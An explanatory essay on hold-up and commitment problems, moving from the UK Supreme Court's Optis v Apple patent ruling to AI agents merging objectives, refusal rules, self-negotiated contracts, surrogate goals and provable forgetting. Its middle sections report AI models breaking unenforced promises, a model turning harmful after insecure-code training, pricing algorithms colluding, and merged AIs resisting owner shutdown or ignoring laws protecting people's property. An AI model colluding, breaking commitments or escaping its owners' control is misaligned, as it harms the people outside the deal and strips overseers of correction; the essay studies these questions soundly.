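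The Supreme Court unanimously set aside both amounts. The trial judge had devised his own method, and the two companies learned of it only from a draft of his judgment. "He had set up the valuation task to fail," the justices wrote, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal was entitled to overturn his figure and calculate its own, but that it relied too heavily on the Google licence. Differences in the patents covered, the products and the circumstances of the negotiation make one deal a poor guide to another.

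The Court of Appeal had held that if a range of royalties is FRAND, the patent owner is entitled to the top of it. The Supreme Court disagreed, as CNA's *Apple wins UK court ruling overturning $502 million patent licence award to Optis* reports. According to Mediafax's *Victorie importantă pentru Apple într-un proces de peste jumătate de miliard de dolari*, it said courts should choose a point in the middle. In the earlier example, where anything from $0 to $1 a phone could count as fair, the top of the range gives the owner the whole value of the feature and leaves the maker no better off for using it, while the middle gives each side $0.50.

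The other part concerns delay. The Court of Appeal had followed a rule that courts setting FRAND terms should ignore limitation periods, so that a user pays for all its past sales however long it has stalled. The Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule but still left Apple liable from 2013 because, as Mediafax explains, the time companies spend negotiating shouldn't benefit the one that held up the licence. The justices thought the point made little financial difference between these two companies. A six-year limit counted back from the 2019 lawsuit would reach 2013 anyway. In other disputes, a user may now avoid paying for its earliest years if the patent owner never contacts it, but probably not if it negotiates slowly.

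Both companies claimed some success. Apple called the ruling important for British innovation. Optis said the court had endorsed findings that Apple had practised hold-out and so pushed down the price of essential patents, according to The Business Times' *Apple wins UK top court case overturning US$502 million patent fee*. If Optis is right about prices, the new trial will be more complicated, because courts estimate fair royalties from past licences. Some of those licences will be too cheap because users stalled, and others too expensive because owners threatened injunctions, as Mr Justice Meade suspected of Samsung's. Oxera's *Reasserting the UK's FRAND framework* notes that experts often argue about which kind of pressure shaped a given licence. Courts are trying to estimate what the parties would have agreed without either kind, and few real licences are negotiated that way.

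### Who interprets the pledge

Nearly eight years after Optis sued, a new judge has to start again on the price. The pledge has had some effect, since nobody in these cases claims a right to $25 a phone for a minor feature. But it depends on the courts that interpret it, and when they disagree, patent owners regain some of their old leverage by choosing where to sue. An owner that can get a quick injunction in a large market can demand the price that market's judges would approve. A user's best defence is to go first to a court likely to set a lower price and persuade it to protect its own proceedings.

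A pledge could leave less to interpretation if it stated a maximum royalty. Since 2007, VITA, a small American body that sets standards for computer hardware, has required members to declare, before it adopts a standard, the highest royalty they will charge. A maker that knows the maximum can decide whether the feature is worth the royalty while other methods are still available. But the patent owner has to set the maximum before anyone knows how much the standard will be used, so it has reason to set it high. ETSI allows owners to publish their terms in advance but doesn't require it.

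The other possibility is for the pledge to leave the price open and name the tribunal. The Court of Justice suggested in *Huawei v ZTE* that the parties could let an independent third party set the royalty, but they have to agree to this after the dispute has begun, when each side knows which court it prefers. A tribunal named in the pledge might still get the price wrong, but Samsung and ZTE would not have had $248 million at stake in the choice of court. ETSI's members would have to agree on the tribunal, and they include companies that did better in Munich and companies that did better in London.

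## Merging the objectives of two AI systems

Patent owners and phone makers fight over royalties because one side's gain is the other's loss. Two AI systems might end such a conflict by merging into one. Dai (2008) raised this idea on an online mailing list in *trade or merge?*, comparing two AIs with two corporations.

Corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses owners bear when the people working for them pursue their own ends. General Motors faced such costs when the Fisher brothers threatened to leave together, eight years after it merged with their company.

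For two AIs, merging means building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai argues that this avoids lasting agency costs because the new AI has no ends of its own, so the originals need to check it only once, while building it. He thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code* points out that a system can send anyone a file, but the file doesn't prove that the machine is running that program. One reply suggests attaching a debugger to the other machine's processor, which a rival may not allow.

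Dai concludes that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, if a third party they all trust can verify the change. That process may stop when two groups remain, because no third party is left to verify it.

A jointly built successor doesn't need this referee, but the handover can create its own hold-up problem. If the seller transfers its workshop before the buyer transfers its factory, the buyer can demand better terms before completing its side of the deal. Transferring assets in small stages would limit the damage, as instalments do for an investor.

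### Combining two goals into one

Suppose the seller and buyer in the running example merge before anyone has spent the 8. Their successor controls both the unit and the buyer's factory, so it gets the full benefit of adapting the unit and ends with 14 instead of 10. It has no price to bargain over because it would be paying itself, and it doesn't need a court to verify the adaptation.

A result in economics explains why Dai chose a weighted average. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would make one party better off without making another worse off. *A fungibility theorem* gives a short version of the result, which holds that if the parties can also choose between plans by lottery, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of their goals, with no negative weights. This can be seen on a graph where each plan is a point, with the seller's payoff on one axis and the buyer's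 on the other. Lotteries fill the gaps between points, so the region has no dents. Pareto-optimal plans lie on its outer edge, and through any point on that edge one can draw a straight line that has the entire region on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

Economists associate the weighted sum with John Harsanyi, but Treutlein points out in a forum comment that Harsanyi's result doesn't specify the weights. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the scale of each party's goal is arbitrary. Recording the seller's payoff in cents instead of euros would make "equal" weights count the seller 100 times as heavily.

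The running example shows another difficulty. Suppose each firm cares only about money and values every extra euro equally. If the seller's firm gets s of the 14 and has weight w, the successor maximizes

w × s + (1 − w) × (14 − s).

The merged system gives the seller all the money if w, the weight on the seller's payoff, is above one half, and gives the buyer all of it if w is below one half. At one half, every division scores the same. No weight therefore makes the system choose 3 for the seller and 11 for the buyer over every other division.

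The weights work better if extra money matters less to each firm the more it receives. If each firm's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the amount, a seller with weight w receives w × 14, so a weight of 3/14, about 21 per cent, gives the seller 3 and the buyer 11. Firms that value each extra unit of money equally could instead agree on shares, as shareholders do, and tell the successor to maximize the total.

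### Bargaining over the weights

Without a merger, the seller ends with 1 and the buyer with 9. Each must do at least as well in the merger, so the seller's share of the merged total of 14 has to be between 1 and 5. They still have to bargain over the split, but they do so before the investment, and the total is the same under any split they accept.

An agent can make a committed demand in this earlier bargain. The table uses the logarithmic version, so each weight corresponds to a share of the 14. In the table, a buyer that has not merged still names the price.

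| Situation when they negotiate | Seller and buyer without a merger | Seller and buyer after negotiating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They split the gain of 4 equally | 1 and 9 | 3 and 11 |
| Buyer has bound itself to accept no merger that gives it less than 12 | 1 and 9 | 2 and 12 |
| Buyer has bound itself to do no business at all unless a merger gives it 13 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 13 |
| Buyer insists on 12 and seller on 3 | 1 and 9 | No merger, 1 and 9 |
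| Seller has already adapted the unit | −7 and 21 | −7 and 21 |

In the second and third rows, the merger has removed the underinvestment, so the buyer's commitment takes money from the seller without reducing the total. In the fourth row, the two commitments are incompatible, and the pair lose the gain of 4. The last row shows that merging protects only investments made afterwards. A seller that spends money before the merger, perhaps to make itself a more attractive partner, can still lose it in the negotiation over weights.

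Weights also last longer than a price. If the successor adapts ten such units, a commitment that cuts the seller's share by 1 per unit reduces its total by 10. But the seller faces the demand only once instead of at every sale.

A party that already profits from threats will want the weights in the merged objective to reflect that profit. For example, the builder of the armed device has no reason to accept a merger that gives it less than the 21 it can already extract.

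Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also recall Schelling's point that someone may gain by sending a representative with different incentives. A firm would like an agent less desperate to reach agreement than the firm itself. People's preferences are hard to choose, but a firm may be able to choose an AI agent's fairly freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing agents this way could become a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. In the running example, a seller's agent that refuses less than 5 and a buyer's agent that refuses less than 11 would never merge.

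An agent that stays outside a merger keeps its leverage over those that merge. Suppose the merged seller and buyer need a licence to use the adapted unit, and a patent owner can set its price after they have spent the 8. The owner can demand 21, so the successor doesn't adapt the unit. If the patent owner had joined too, the three would have had no royalty to negotiate. But each party would prefer to join last, once the others depend on it.

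### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when the parties disagree about this.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

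A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Once it sees the cake, the colour doesn't affect its choice, because neither person's enjoyment depends on the colour. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake. If her weight is higher, it gives her the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that every policy based on fixed weights leaves at least one of the two worse off than the bet would.

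Their solution multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought the cake was 90% likely to be red while Bob thought it 10% likely. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has nine times his weight, so she gets the whole cake. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) explains that the machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well a decision serves that party, and shifts priority towards whoever predicts better.

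In the running example, suppose the seller starts with a weight of 25 per cent and is 90 per cent sure that the adaptation will work, while the buyer thinks the odds are even. If it works, the seller's weight rises to 37.5 per cent. If it fails, the weight drops to about 6 per cent, so the seller has in effect given a warranty. By its own estimate of the odds, each side expects its weight to rise on average, the seller's from 25 to about 34 per cent and the buyer's from 75 to about 78 per cent.

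The rule can be harsh on a poor forecaster. If Alice and Bob disagree as sharply about three separate cakes, and all three are red, she ends with 729 times his weight. Bob would then want to leave. If he could take his share of the assets with him, Alice's winnings would be worthless, and she wouldn't have accepted the bet. A merger therefore needs a firm commitment from both sides, although they only have to make it once. Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes, so neither can gain by misstating its expectations.

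### Checking what a real system wants

Much of the criticism of Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, was about its assumption that AIs have explicit goals to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a later forum post, argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, the formulas that score outcomes. Without them, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions would be little better than saying that people could. The post compares AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

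Two AI systems could merge their objectives if they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. They could then train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some future AIs may have goals that separate cleanly from the rest of the network, and they might outcompete other AIs because they can merge. But this method doesn't work for systems whose goals nobody can locate.

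According to Hadfield and Koh, developers train current AI systems towards objectives, but nobody can be sure what the resulting systems are optimizing. They compare the developer's incomplete description of a goal to an incomplete contract. If two firms build a successor from such a description, it may do something neither intended in a case the description left out. The agency costs that Dai hoped to avoid would then return, and the firms would have to keep monitoring the successor.

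Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models' choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility, but they also cite a 2025 study by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that questioned whether models' preferences are stable or easy to steer. In another experiment they cite, Jan Betley and co-authors trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested that a user unhappy with their spouse try hiring an assassin. A successor trained to maximize a weighted sum of two systems' objectives could likewise pass every test of that sum and still have picked up something else in training.

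Two firms could try a cruder merger with today's models by giving one model a written instruction to maximize the sum of their profits and letting a company they both trust run it. Both firms could read the instruction, but they couldn't check every way the model might interpret it. The two models that Yao and colleagues tested reliably maximized one company's profit, which is mildly encouraging, but neither had to serve two companies at once.

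Owners' control over their AIs is another obstacle to merging. Dai noted in 2019 that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people. He worried that safe designs might lose out for this reason. If two trading firms merge their AIs, a firm that can retrain or switch off the successor can also reopen the bargain over how the objectives are weighted.

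In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, also from 2019, Dai described a way to merge objectives that doesn't require explicit goals. A company could staff itself with copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. If all the copies were loyal to the chief executive, the company would avoid most of the internal costs that come from people wanting different things. This is closer to a takeover than to a compromise, since one person's goals replace everyone else's.

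Trading is also getting cheaper, which weakens the case for merging. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of making and enforcing contracts and verifying identities. Dai assumed that these costs would remain while merging became easier.

### Does the comparison with firms hold?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the property-rights theory of the firm to ask when AI makes central control more efficient. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running one asset, such as a café. All three can make investments that no contract covers. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties might join.

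Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. The comparison between these arrangements depends on two numbers. The coordination gain λ is the factor by which an investment's yield rises when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the investment's yield that a manager could get without headquarters.

Suppose a manager's extra effort yields v when she works with headquarters and her own café alone. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, she gets λv/6 of it if headquarters owns the cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

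λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore always yields more when the condition holds, and it can yield more even when the condition fails.

In the basic running example, the seller can't sell the adapted unit to anyone else, so α is 0 and any coordination gain would favour central ownership. In the workshop example, the seller could get 6 of the 12 by reworking the unit for another customer, so α is one half and central ownership is favoured only if λ exceeds 2.5.

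The result changes if the manager knows things she can't pass on, such as what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters can't use the café without her knowledge, so she should own it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case for local ownership by recording more of what managers know. It also lets headquarters handle more assets at once. With N identical managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only K of their assets, the condition becomes

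λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate five of them, and only about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten.

In the model, central ownership weakens the managers' incentives because they remain separate people who expect to bargain over the proceeds. If two AIs merged into a successor with a single goal, it would pay the 8 itself and receive the full 12, so its incentives would not be weakened in this way. Merging objectives could therefore work where buying the other firm would not, but only if the successor really has one goal.

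Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some control to remain decentralized even among machines. Some decisions have to be local because signals take time to travel. AI agents may also create more situations that contracts fail to cover, so separate agents may need residual control rights, as firms do.

Their evidence so far comes from ordinary firms. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These examples fit the theory that cheaper information favours central control, but in each case an owner directs its own business rather than pooling its goals with another owner's.

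### What concentration costs the people outside

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several political risks. Large organizations have more money and reason to lobby. Companies whose AI systems search, summarize and select information could also become gatekeepers of public debate. People who have less say over decisions may see less point in education, which could make them less active in civic life. They think the severity of these risks depends on whether anyone can hold those with concentrated power to account.

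The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied in his 2019 post that merged AIs won't need laws to deal with each other, so they would have no reason of their own to keep the laws that protect people's property.

Merging can also create a hold-up problem for those it leaves out. Suppose two buyers each value a plain unit at 10 and an adapted one at 22. They bid against each other, so the seller can get about 22 for an adapted unit and keep 14 after its costs, and it adapts the unit. If the two buyers merge their objectives, the seller faces a single buyer that offers 1, and it leaves the unit plain. The buyers together gain 9 and the seller loses 13, so the total surplus falls by 4.

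Competition authorities can block such a merger between companies. They may find it harder to notice that two purchasing agents share an objective, especially since separate systems can sometimes reach a similar result without sharing one. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

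## Protecting AI agents against demands already committed

Two agents can merge, sign a contract or exchange hostages only while both are still free to choose. The owner threatened by the armed device cannot use these remedies, because the builder fixed the demand before the owner heard of it. A seller that has spent its 8 is in much the same position if the buyer has bound itself to pay only 1 for the adapted unit. The seller can then only accept or refuse, so its protection has to come from how the buyer expected it to respond.

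### Refusing some of the time

A seller known to refuse every price below 15 would deter low offers but also lose the trade when a buyer honestly offers 14. Yudkowsky has described a rule that loses fewer trades. The seller decides which price is fair and accepts anything worse only some of the time, just rarely enough that the buyer gains nothing by offering it.

The deal is worth 22 to the buyer, so it keeps 7 at the fair price of 15 and would keep 21 at a price of 1. If the seller accepts an offer of 1 with a probability of one third, the buyer gets 21 × 1/3 = 7 on average, the same as paying 15. At any lower probability, the buyer does worse by offering 1 than by paying 15. For an offer p below 15, the seller can accept with a probability of up to 7/(22 − p) without making the low offer more profitable than the fair price.

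| Offer | Buyer keeps if the seller accepts | Seller accepts with probability at most | Seller's average result under the rule | Seller's result if it always accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 14 | 8 | 7/8 | 4.25 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 7/11 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 | 1/3 | −7.67 | −7 |

A buyer that binds itself to an offer of 1 before meeting the seller also averages at most 7, so it gains nothing by committing first.

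The owner facing the device can use the same rule, with a fair payment of zero. If the device costs 3 to build, building it loses money when the owner pays the 21 less than one time in seven. If destroying the owner's property after a refusal also cost the builder 21, the owner could pay just under four times in seven and building the device would still lose money. An owner that knows nothing about the builder's costs has to refuse every time to be sure the device is unprofitable.

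### Keeping to the rule

When the random draw calls for a refusal, a seller following causal decision theory accepts anyway, because its cost is sunk and 1 is better than nothing. A buyer that foresees this offers 1, so the rule protects such a seller only if the seller binds itself to it before adapting the unit. An agent following functional decision theory would keep to the rule without being bound, but the buyer would still have to know it was dealing with such an agent.

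A firm could take the decision away from its AI model by giving a small separate program the sole power to accept offers. The buyer then has to verify that the program really has that power, that its random draws are not rigged, and that a refusal is final. If the buyer could repeat its offer of 1 after each refusal, it would have a 70 per cent chance of success within three tries.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems could make their commitments visible to each other. Direct inspection is difficult because today's systems are opaque, and an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before anyone looks inside it. A much more powerful arbitrator could judge whether an agent intends to keep its commitments, though running it might cost more than the resulting deals are worth. Agents could also vouch for each other. If A trusts B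 because they share many components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, A and C can reach an agreement through B. Leskelä points out that a better ability to commit also makes threats easier to use.

Against a buyer that offers 1 regardless of the rule, the seller loses only two thirds of 1 on average by following it. The combined loss to buyer and seller is much larger, because a unit worth 22 to the buyer goes unsold two times in three. The seller's bigger risk is adapting the unit in the belief that the rule will work. If some buyers ignore the rule and always offer 1, adapting is worthwhile only if about four in five buyers respond to the rule, about the same share as when the seller relies on buyers' own sense of fairness.

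A buyer may fail to respond because it committed before it learned of the rule, or because it can't tell which sellers follow it. Someone who builds devices at a cost of 3 each profits as long as more than one owner in seven pays. An owner that refuses when many others pay therefore still gets a device, although its refusal slightly protects the others.

The parties may also disagree about what is fair. A buyer that ignores the seller's cost might sincerely think 11 is fair. The seller then refuses four times in eleven, which on average wastes 8 and leaves the seller with −1, so it would have done better to leave the unit plain. The rule still gives the buyer no reason to pretend that 11 is fair, because the buyer averages 7 whichever price it offers. But that holds only if the buyer knows it faces the rule. A buyer that is confident most sellers will back down can still expect to gain by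 committing to a low price.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

An agent doesn't need a refusal rule for a demand that an enforceable contract already rules out. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could draw up such contracts on their own. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of 16 squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move. One held red chips and the other blue. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each unused chip earned 5. On 20 of the 80 boards both players could finish alone, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only the player with red chips could.

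A player could promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise, so whichever player helped first was open to hold-up. The six models broke 32 per cent of such promises on average, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smallest Qwen model.

In other versions, the players could negotiate a contract before anyone moved. One type of contract listed the squares each player would supply chips for, and software transferred the chips automatically. A player that had run out of chips when a transfer was due scored zero. With these contracts, the pairs earned 89 per cent of the highest possible total, compared with 77 per cent without a contract. On the boards where neither could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time instead of 61.

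Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, with both players finishing only 46 per cent of the time. A separate model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered a move. The players agreed to cover about as many squares as in the software version, but they traded less afterwards. When they turned down a further trade, they cited the contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under the software version, even though the contract usually wasn't enough to get both players to the goal.

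Contracts didn't stop the stronger player from using its position. When only one player needed help, the software contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. But under a third type of contract, which let the players divide the points for finishing, the stronger player gained 7.4 points on average by making take-it-or-leave-it offers. A contract enforces whatever terms the agents reach, including terms that one of them obtained by refusing to move.

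Such a contract prevents a later demand if the agents sign it before either depends on the other. Each must also be able to verify the terms and trust whatever carries them out. That was easy on a board where both could see every square and chip. It would be harder for the adapted unit, for the same reason that escrow failed there. The models were also modest by late-2026 standards, and Wyse and colleagues didn't let them renegotiate or test them against other models.

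### Giving a threat a harmless target

If an agent can't prevent threats, its owner may still be able to make them harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, credit Tobias Baumann with proposing surrogate goals for this purpose in 2017. The owner gives its agent an extra goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. A rival that would have threatened to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business can now threaten to burn $100 instead. Both threats have the same effect on the agent and cost the rival $100 to carry out, but the owner loses nothing if the rival burns the money.

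Suppose the owner of the thing worth 22 has an agent that pays 60 per cent of the time when the builder demands 21. With the real device, the owner loses 21 if the agent pays and 22 if it doesn't, or 21.4 on average. If the builder instead threatens to burn the 3 that the device would have cost, and the agent pays just as often, the owner loses 21 when the agent pays and nothing when it doesn't, or 12.6 on average. The builder collects as much as before.

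A surrogate goal therefore lowers the harm without preventing the demand. It works only if the builder believes that the agent minds the burned money as much as the destruction. This may be hard to prove, since the owner would gain by secretly telling its agent to ignore the harmless threat. Even a builder that is convinced has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats, but a builder that hasn't heard of the surrogate goal would then carry out real threats a little more often.

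Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others of that generation. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. The researchers checked whether a model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had given in to the original threat before they changed anything.

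The simplest of their four methods was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. The other two used three separate requests, in which the model decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten scenario. The model didn't see the original threat when it answered, so it couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning money harms nobody. One of these two methods used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

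Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step methods came close, and the prompt did much worse. Tests for side effects included 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step methods changed the models' choices there by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's performance held up.

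These results come from simplified conditions. In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner could also answer the rumours with advertisements, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. No real threatener took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would find the surrogate goal believable.

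### When both sides stand firm

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that make every outcome of a conflict at least as good for both sides as the corresponding outcome without the agreement, while leaving their strategic position unchanged. The two sides don't have to agree on who would have won. In the 2022 version, each side hands its decisions to a representative, and the two sides jointly tell the representatives to play a less harmful version of the game with different goals.

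Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements in which the sides first play the game with worthless tokens. A binding commitment then turns the result into actions and payments. One scheme adds an outsider who bets on the result.

The scheme can be applied to the adapted unit. Suppose the buyer and seller are bargaining over its value of 22, and each can be firm or soft. A firm side gets 15 against a soft one, which gets 7. Two soft sides get 11 each, and two firm sides don't trade. Under the scheme, they agree that if both are firm, they will trade anyway and pay the whole 22 to an outsider. If the outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this, it will pay up to 2.2 in advance for the right to the money, so each side gains up to 1.1 whatever happens. They can't keep the 22 themselves, because that would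 make deadlock less painful and give both more reason to be firm.

This scheme removes the waste but leaves the demand as profitable as before, because a side that would have won by being firm still wins. Each side must be able to verify that the other can't back out after seeing the tokens. Neither side can make other commitments before selling the bet, and the price must stay hidden until both have played.

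Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a bet can help in any game except one where no outcome would give the sides a higher total than those they might actually reach. To compare methods that don't need an outsider, they generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. The 2022 method could improve 6.4 per cent of them. Token games with payments between the two sides could improve 46.3 per cent, but in 33 per cent of all the games only one side could gain. Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often they would help. Some games allow several improvements, and the sides may disagree about which to choose.

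### Agents that can forget

Hold-up can also arise when a seller has to reveal its product before anyone will buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed that a buyer won't pay for information without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that AI agents could solve this by provably forgetting what they have seen. The agent would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running, and that program deletes the information if there is no deal.

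Suppose an inventor spends 8 to improve an idea, which raises its value to one buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer deposits 15, and its agent studies the idea inside the sealed environment. If the agent keeps the idea, the inventor gets the 15. Otherwise the agent forgets the idea and the buyer gets its money back. The inventor is paid only for a good idea, as with a strict option. The software checks only whether the agent kept the idea, so nobody has to judge how good it is.

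This prevents the buyer from taking the idea for nothing, but it doesn't prevent a low offer. A buyer could have its agent reject every idea and then offer 1. The buyer would no longer know what it was buying, but it might not care at that price, and an inventor with no other customer would accept.

Forgetting can also protect a group from someone who profits from a violent reputation. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little, so that later owners pay more. If all the owners visibly forget what the gang has done, killing no longer affects later offers, and the gang accepts small payments. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, because the gang still wants to scare the others.

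Forgetting can also help the side making the demand. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet, the seller asks for $10,000, and each waits for the other to give way. A buyer that keeps forgetting how long it has waited never reaches the point of giving up. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which the seller sees this and gives in, so the buyer has in effect committed to its demand by damaging its own memory.

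In each case, the other side has to verify that the hardware is genuine, that the program deletes the information, and that no copy has left the sealed environment. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing the timing and patterns of its memory use. Careful programming can reduce these leaks. The hardware can't prove anything about copies the buyer obtained elsewhere.
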